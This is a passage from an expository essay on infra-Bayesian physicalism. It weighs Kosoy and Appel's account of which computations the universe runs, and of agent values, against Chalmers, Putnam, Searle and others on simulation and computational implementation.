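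The philosopher David Chalmers (2018) argues in *The Virtual and the Real* that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions, and that some are also real examples of what they imitate. A virtual calculator, for instance, is a real calculator because it calculates. Juul (2019) replies in *Virtual Reality* that virtual worlds always copy their originals selectively, so even the most detailed virtual car leaves something out. A paperclip is more like the car than the calculator, because using it requires physical contact with paper.

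Chalmers's account of language also counts against treating the two paperclips as equivalent. *Précis of Reality+* compares a simulated Earth with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Many philosophers think that the word "water" refers to that liquid when the planet's inhabitants use it, but not when we do. By the same reasoning, people who had always lived in a simulation would be right to call their digital objects paperclips, but someone outside who asked for a paperclip would not be asking for one of those.

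Chalmers argues that if we live in a simulation, most of our ordinary beliefs are still true. On his view, photons are whatever plays the role of photons in our physics, and in a simulation digital entities play that role. Horgan disagrees, and Chalmers replies that Horgan would have to call our theories of space false even if they captured the world's mathematical structure and made successful predictions. If Chalmers is right, people in a simulation lose little by being there, but it doesn't follow that people outside should accept simulated goods in place of physical ones.

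The case for valuing a simulated person is much stronger. Chalmers argues that simulated beings can matter morally in roughly the way humans do if they are conscious. Searle thought a simulation would lack a mind because thinking depends on the biology of the brain, just as lactation depends on the biology of the breast, and simulating lactation produces no milk. But the comparison with milk or rain assumes that thinking is like them, which is what Searle needs to prove. A simulated calculator really does arithmetic, and Searle's opponents think feeling pain is more like doing arithmetic than like producing milk.

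A physicalist agent can't hedge between these views. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Searle is right. A fire threatens both a house with one person inside and a separate server that simulates another person, and there is time to save only one. All else equal, the 20 percent chance is a reason to save the person in the house. A physicalist agent can't act on that reason, because its loss can depend on what the two people are like, but not on what they are made of. Adding neurons to the description of a person doesn't help, because the server can simulate neurons too.

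Suppose a mining company offers to scan a valley, run a perfect simulation of it and then dig up the original. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, compares virtual environments with scientific computer simulations. If a cat in virtual reality is a real object, then presumably so is the river in a hydrologist's flood model. Chalmers answered Beisbart and other critics in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020) by explaining more fully what digital objects are. His account may explain what the river in the model is, but hardly anyone would accept that river as a replacement for a physical one.

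A physicalist agent would accept the perfect simulation. Once the simulation runs, the valley adds no value, because the theory doesn't count copies. Juul's point about selective copying gives the valley some protection, since any simulation we could build would leave out most of the soil and insects. But that protection holds only if the loss function includes the soil and insects, and only until somebody builds a better simulation.

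### Experiences and particular objects

Values that concern experience or social life, such as the wish to avoid pain, to have friends or to be treated fairly, attach more naturally to computations. Kosoy and Appel thought that most human values were of this kind. An argument from Chalmers supports them. He argues that life in a sufficiently rich virtual world is roughly as valuable as life on a newly terraformed planet, which is roughly as valuable as ordinary life. But a new planet has no ancient forests or family graves, and somebody who cares about those things could reject the second comparison or say that "roughly" hides the loss.

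Even valuing experience causes some trouble. Kosoy describes a selfish physicalist agent that wants the universe to run the agent's program with input representing a nice bath and tasty food. A machine could supply the same input without a bath. Robert Nozick imagined such an experience machine to show that we want more than pleasant experiences. Chalmers defends life in virtual worlds but leaves open whether life in Nozick's machine could be good, partly because of worries about autonomy. De Blanc's objection to reward signals also applies to Kosoy's example, because that agent would be content to manipulate its own inputs.

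Some people simply prefer real things to simulated ones. Champagne (2024) describes a teenager who heard the plot of a film about a hero defending reality against an all-encompassing simulation and asked, "Who cares if it's real?" Champagne answers that many people care.

IBP can represent some attachments to particular objects. Suppose a thief replaces a widow's wedding ring with a perfect copy, and she never notices. The history of a world with the theft differs from the history of a world without it, so a loss function that depends on whole histories can rank the theft as worse. But the agent can't prefer the world with the original ring to a complete simulation of that world, in which a simulated widow has worn a simulated ring since her wedding. If its loss function instead values rings one at a time, a much smaller simulation will satisfy it.

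### One domain for everyone's values

In return, the theory gives an exact definition of when two agents have the same goals. All physicalist loss functions share the domain elΓ, so a robot and a person who consider the same programs have the same goals exactly when their loss functions agree on every pair (y, α) in that domain. Kosoy and Appel expected this to make it easier to transfer a user's values to an AI with a different body.

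The definition also works for selfish agents. A selfish agent's loss function refers to its own program, so two agents who each want only their own happiness have different loss functions. A robot with the same loss function as a selfish Alice wants Alice to be happy and doesn't care about its own happiness.

But any fixed ontology would provide a common domain. Two agents that both assign utilities to the positions in de Blanc's corridor can compare their goals just as easily. The advantage of computations is again that the bridge transform connects them to every physical hypothesis. The definition also covers only exact agreement. A loss function that differs from Alice's on one pair in a billion and one that is the exact opposite of hers both count only as different from hers, so designers would also need a way to measure how much a difference matters.

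Two agents also cannot share a value that the domain leaves out. If Alice wants the physical valley to survive, no function on elΓ fully represents her wish. An AI could have the exact loss function its designers wrote down for her and still let the company dig up the valley once the simulation was running.

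## Is there a fact of the matter about which computations the universe runs?

A physicalist agent's loss depends only on the pair (y, α), so its values are only as definite as α, the record of what the universe runs. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are definite facts about what the universe runs. If every object ran every program, α would always contain just the true y, and the agent could not start a happy life or prevent a miserable one.

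### The rock and the automaton

Hilary Putnam argued for nearly this conclusion in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. His argument concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock lies on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.

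Putnam then defines a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". In seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton step by step. The same trick works for any automaton without inputs, so if implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, the rock has a mind. Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally, arguing that what an object computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

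Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that an object must do more than pass through the right states once to implement an automaton. A real implementation would go from a to b reliably. The rock went from a to b at 12:01, but a passing cloud might have sent it into some other state. The automaton may also have rules for states that never occur on a particular run. If D must follow C, something in the object has to ensure that it would, even if C never occurs, and nothing in the rock does.

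These requirements are easy to meet. Chalmers showed that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it, like a mark on the rock.

Adding inputs and outputs rules out the rock but leaves strange cases. For example, one machine might answer 0 to every number, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a memory that records its inputs, it also implements the second. Chalmers therefore proposed automata whose states have many components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another according to the automaton's rules. Very few objects meet these conditions for a complex automaton.

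Not everyone accepts that counterfactuals can settle which computations a system runs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued that over a finite period every open system at least goes through the sequence of states in an automaton's run on a given input, and concluded that a functional account can never explain feelings. Tim Maudlin had raised a related puzzle. Blocking a connection in a part of the system that is idle at the time makes some counterfactuals false, but it is hard to believe that this changes what the system feels.

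### A test that varies the output

IBP's test also relies on counterfactuals. Chalmers asks what the object would do next if it were in a different physical state, whereas a physicalist agent asks whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* classifies many accounts by how they restrict the mapping between an object's physical states and a computation's states. IBP doesn't require such a mapping, so Putnam's construction doesn't apply to it. Suppose someone matches a rock's states with the moves of a chess program playing against itself. To list the matches, they first have to work out the moves. If the program had played differently, the list would have changed but the rock would not. The universe therefore runs the chess program where someone prepared the list, not in the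 rock. Jack Copeland similarly objects to Putnam that whoever constructs such a mapping does the work of describing the object.

IBP also gives the intuitive answer about the two machines that always output 0. Let Γ include a program that outputs 1 if a certain large number is prime and 0 if it isn't. The machine with the memory records the number and prints 0, and it would do the same if the number's primality were different, so under IBP it does not run the primality test.

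In other cases the test is much more permissive than Chalmers's, because it requires no particular internal structure. For example, a printed table of logarithms counts as running the programs that calculate its entries. Chalmers was troubled that a giant lookup table might be as conscious as a person. A physicalist agent avoids this result only if the program it cares about outputs the details of what happens in the brain, not just the person's behaviour.

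The solar system also runs any program that calculates where Mars will be next year, because Mars's position depends on the program's output. The view that every physical system computes something is called limited pancomputationalism. Campbell and Yang report in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that people usually think this view trivializes computation. But IBP needs something like it. An agent that wants diamonds can value real carbon only because the carbon runs a program for the physics of carbon.

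The test doesn't require a causal connection to any particular place, either. Kosoy has proposed identifying an agent partly by checking that the universe really runs the calculations the agent seems to perform on its computer. Kosoy conceded that this check might be too weak, because it doesn't seem to connect those calculations causally with what the agent observes. If the computer shows a correct answer by accident, the same calculation run in another galaxy would satisfy the condition.

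All these verdicts assume that the agent has the right hypothesis about what depends on what. When Filan asked whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs, Kosoy answered that the prior allows any connection, or none, and that evidence narrows the possibilities. The prior therefore allows a hypothesis in which the grain of a rock encodes a chess game. But if that hypothesis takes 40 more bits to describe than ordinary geology, a simplicity prior makes it about a trillion times less probable. IBP's defence against Putnam therefore depends partly on Occam's razor.

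### Why one probability distribution is not enough

A reader asked Kosoy whether the theory could use ordinary probability instead. Kosoy replied that the bridge transform would then imply, more or less, that every program is always running.

Suppose an agent considers P equally likely to output 0 or 1, and a blank screen has no connection with P. The transform then allows a probability of at most 0.5 that P does not run. If Murphy put 0.6 on α = {0, 1}, the case where P does not run, the swap that changes every output to 0 would put at least 0.6 on output 0. The agent gives that output only 0.5, so the transform would not allow that contribution. If the agent instead had Knightian uncertainty about the output, the transform would allow any probability up to 1 that P does not run.

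For a program with no connection to the physical world, the limit is always the probability of its least likely output.

| What the agent believes about the output | Highest probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|
| Knightian uncertainty | 1 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 0 with probability 0.99, 1 with probability 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Twenty binary digits, all combinations equally likely | About 0.000001 |
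| Certain | 0 |

Even these small amounts appear only in contributions whose probabilities add up to less than one. If they add up to one, the program certainly runs. In Kosoy's example, the universe is always running 2 + 2. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no distributions in which it is 5.

The agent would also make bad choices. Suppose it assigns 99 percent probability to staying at home, which has a loss of 2, and 1 percent to walking into traffic, which has a loss of 10. It scores a policy by discarding the probability that it does anything else. In effect, that probability goes to an imaginary outcome with no loss, which Kosoy and Appel call "Nirvana". Staying at home scores 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and walking into traffic scores 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the agent walks into traffic. Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour prevents this, because the agent then has complete distributions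 for each policy.

### Whatever the agent knows counts as running

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also include a mathematical fact directly. By Proposition 2.7 of the original theory, if a hypothesis allows only computational universes where some fact holds, every α derived from it contains only such universes. The fact then counts as manifest whatever the physical world is like.

Suppose two physicalist agents, Ann and Bea, examine the same empty room. Ann's hypothesis leaves open whether S, the life of suffering, outputs 0 or 1, while Bea's specifies that it outputs 1. Neither hypothesis contains anything physical that depends on S. Under the conservative transform, Ann concludes that S does not run and Bea concludes that it does, which adds 10 to her loss. So whether the universe runs S seems to depend on what an agent knows about mathematics.

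This disagreement would have been milder under the original transform. Ann would have allowed that S might be running, so her belief would have been vaguer than Bea's but consistent with it.

Kosoy and Appel raised the problem themselves in 2021 and gave a tentative reply. First, an agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a fact, its memory makes the fact manifest. Second, another agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist must agree that the fact is manifest if the first agent learns it. They concluded only that manifest facts are possibly objective in some sense.

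The reply works well if Bea learned her fact by calculation. Her memory would then differ if S had a different output, as a calculator's display would. In that case, Ann was mistaken about what the universe contained, because her hypothesis left out Bea's memory.

But suppose Bea's designers tossed a coin to decide what to write in her prior, and happened to be right. Her memory would contain a 1 no matter what S output. An observer who knew about the coin would have no reason to think that S runs, but Bea has to think that it does, because all her hypotheses include the fact. The reply covers only facts that an agent has learned, not assumptions its designers built in.

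The real α can't be defined as what an agent with complete knowledge would believe, because an agent that knew every program's output would count every program as running, even in an empty universe. A useful definition has to hold the laws of physics fixed and treat the mathematical facts as open. If the world determines what would happen physically for each possible y, then α is objective, and agents differ only in how much they know about it.

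It is hard to see what would make such counterfactuals true. An engineer can test one of Chalmers's counterfactuals by putting a machine in a different state, but no experiment can make 7 × 9 equal 42. There is good indirect evidence in the case of an ordinary calculator. If it gets a thousand other products right, it presumably shows 63 because 7 × 9 is 63. The evidence is weaker for a program that has only one relevant output and no similar cases to compare it with, and a person's life may be such a program.

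### The conjectured agreement theorem

Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalist agents agree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior, and each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each agent's prior is about its own observations. An AI and its user may therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, the AI might conclude that a distant superintelligence is simulating it, although its user would have no reason to think so.

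Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy a theorem like Aumann's agreement theorem, because they don't privilege their own points of view. Kosoy and Appel thought such a result would matter for alignment, because an AI and its user can have the same loss function and still want different things if they disagree about which programs run. A theorem might also rule out hypotheses that it would be irrational for the user to believe.

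Nobody appears to have published a proof of an infra-Bayesian version of Aumann's theorem. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed the question among those for which it wasn't clear how to begin. Aumann's theorem is about single probabilities, so an infra-Bayesian version would have to define agreement between sets of distributions. It would presumably also require the agents to share a prior, but Ann and Bea have different priors. Even a proof wouldn't show that there is an objective fact to agree about, because two agents with the same prior could agree and both be wrong.

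### Which programs belong in Γ

One critic who considered IBP a plausible guess told Kosoy that it was still unclear how to relate Γ to any philosophical view of computation the critic understood. Kosoy instead judges philosophical claims by whether one can build an elegant and coherent theory around them that meets reasonable requirements. The mathematics leaves some important choices about Γ open.

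Kosoy and Appel built Γ from the programs that the agent's own computer can execute. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* instead uses a finite set that covers the computations "we care about". The difference can affect the answer, for example when a screen shows whether P and another program, Q, have the same output, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about both.

| How the agent treats Q | Possible α | Does P run? (conservative transform) |
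|---|---|---|
| As a program in Γ | {00, 11} or {01, 10} | Not by itself; only its relation to Q is settled |
| As part of the physical state | {0} or {1} | Yes |
| Leaves it out | {0, 1} | No |

Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.16 shows that these three treatments give consistent answers under the original transform. Leaving Q out gives the vaguest belief, and including it in Γ gives the most informative one, once the agent fills in Q's actual output. Under the conservative transform, however, the second and third rows contradict each other. So if P were a life of suffering, the agent's loss would depend on how somebody had classified Q.

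The choice of encoding matters less. If R always outputs the opposite of P, and the agent knows this, then by Proposition 2.15 adding R to Γ doesn't change what the original transform implies about P, since the agent can work out R's output from P's. But this applies only to translations the agent already knows.

The programs also have to be very specific. One of Ogren's examples is a program for how a particular version of ChatGPT would answer a misspelled question about birds if all its random bits were 0. A real conversation with other random bits would run a different program. Similarly, one person hearing two slightly different sounds corresponds to two entries in Γ. A loss function meant to protect the person has to treat an enormous number of programs as versions of the same life.

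### Computations that run only in part

A list of running programs is only a rough summary of α. With two one-bit programs and the true y fixed at 00, α could be any of the eight sets of output pairs that contain 00. Four of these correspond to such a list: neither program, only the first, only the second, or both. The set {00, 11} implies only that the outputs are equal. Each of the remaining three rules out a single pair. For instance, {00, 01, 10} rules out only the case where both programs output 1.

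The exceptions soon outnumber the other sets as the number of programs grows. With ten one-bit programs, α could be any of 2¹⁰²³ sets for a given y, and only 1,024 of them correspond to lists of running programs. The loss function must assign a value to every set, but the theory gives no guidance on choosing those values.

Programs that never halt raise a smaller difficulty. The made-up outputs that y assigns them, which Ogren reads as claims about what the result would be if the program halted, are harmless for beliefs about the physical world, but these programs complicate the treatment of values. Suppose a program simulates an endless life and would report the result only at the end. A computer could simulate that life for a billion years without settling the program's output, so the program would never count as running. To count the life, Γ has to include programs that stop after a given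 number of steps and report the state reached so far. A hypothesis can also include one of the made-up outputs as a claim, in which case the program would count as running and no evidence could correct the mistake.

### Whether the theory needs physical states

The reader who asked Kosoy about the purpose of the physical states in Φ suggested starting with beliefs about Γ alone. Kosoy answered that these are not enough, because the loss function and the rule for scoring policies both depend on α. Beliefs about pairs (y, α) might be enough with the right prior, which Kosoy thought was arguably the one you get by applying the bridge transform to simple physical hypotheses. A simplicity prior over suitable beliefs about pairs might be roughly equivalent, but nobody knows the best prior for a general intelligence, and specifying it may require Φ.

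The reader had also asked how the agent learns from Φ which things in the world its values refer to. Kosoy replied that Φ was not supposed to provide this, since according to IBP the pairs (y, α) are simply the correct ontology.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* goes further and calls the details of Φ "of minimal importance". Φ can be the set of histories of a cellular automaton or of a repeated game, or even the set of possible α.

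Dropping Φ could still change the agent's prior. Any physical hypothesis becomes a belief about pairs if one adds the instruction "apply the bridge transform", but this makes it longer, and a belief that lists running programs directly wouldn't need the instruction. If the instruction took 100 bits, such beliefs would gain a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in the prior over physical hypotheses, unless the language for describing hypotheses had the transform built in. Kosoy gave Filan the same figure for the advantage that a hostile simulator might gain from a short bridge rule.

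Without Φ, the theory would contain no rocks for Putnam's argument to apply to, but it would also lose its account of what makes it true that the universe runs a program. Some physicists accept a picture like this, in which computation is more basic than matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with the traditional view that there is no software without hardware. Kosoy's claim about the correct ontology doesn't require taking a side, since an agent could value only computations even if the world is made of matter. But finding out whether a particular server was running S would still require a physical description of the server and a rule for getting from that description to α.
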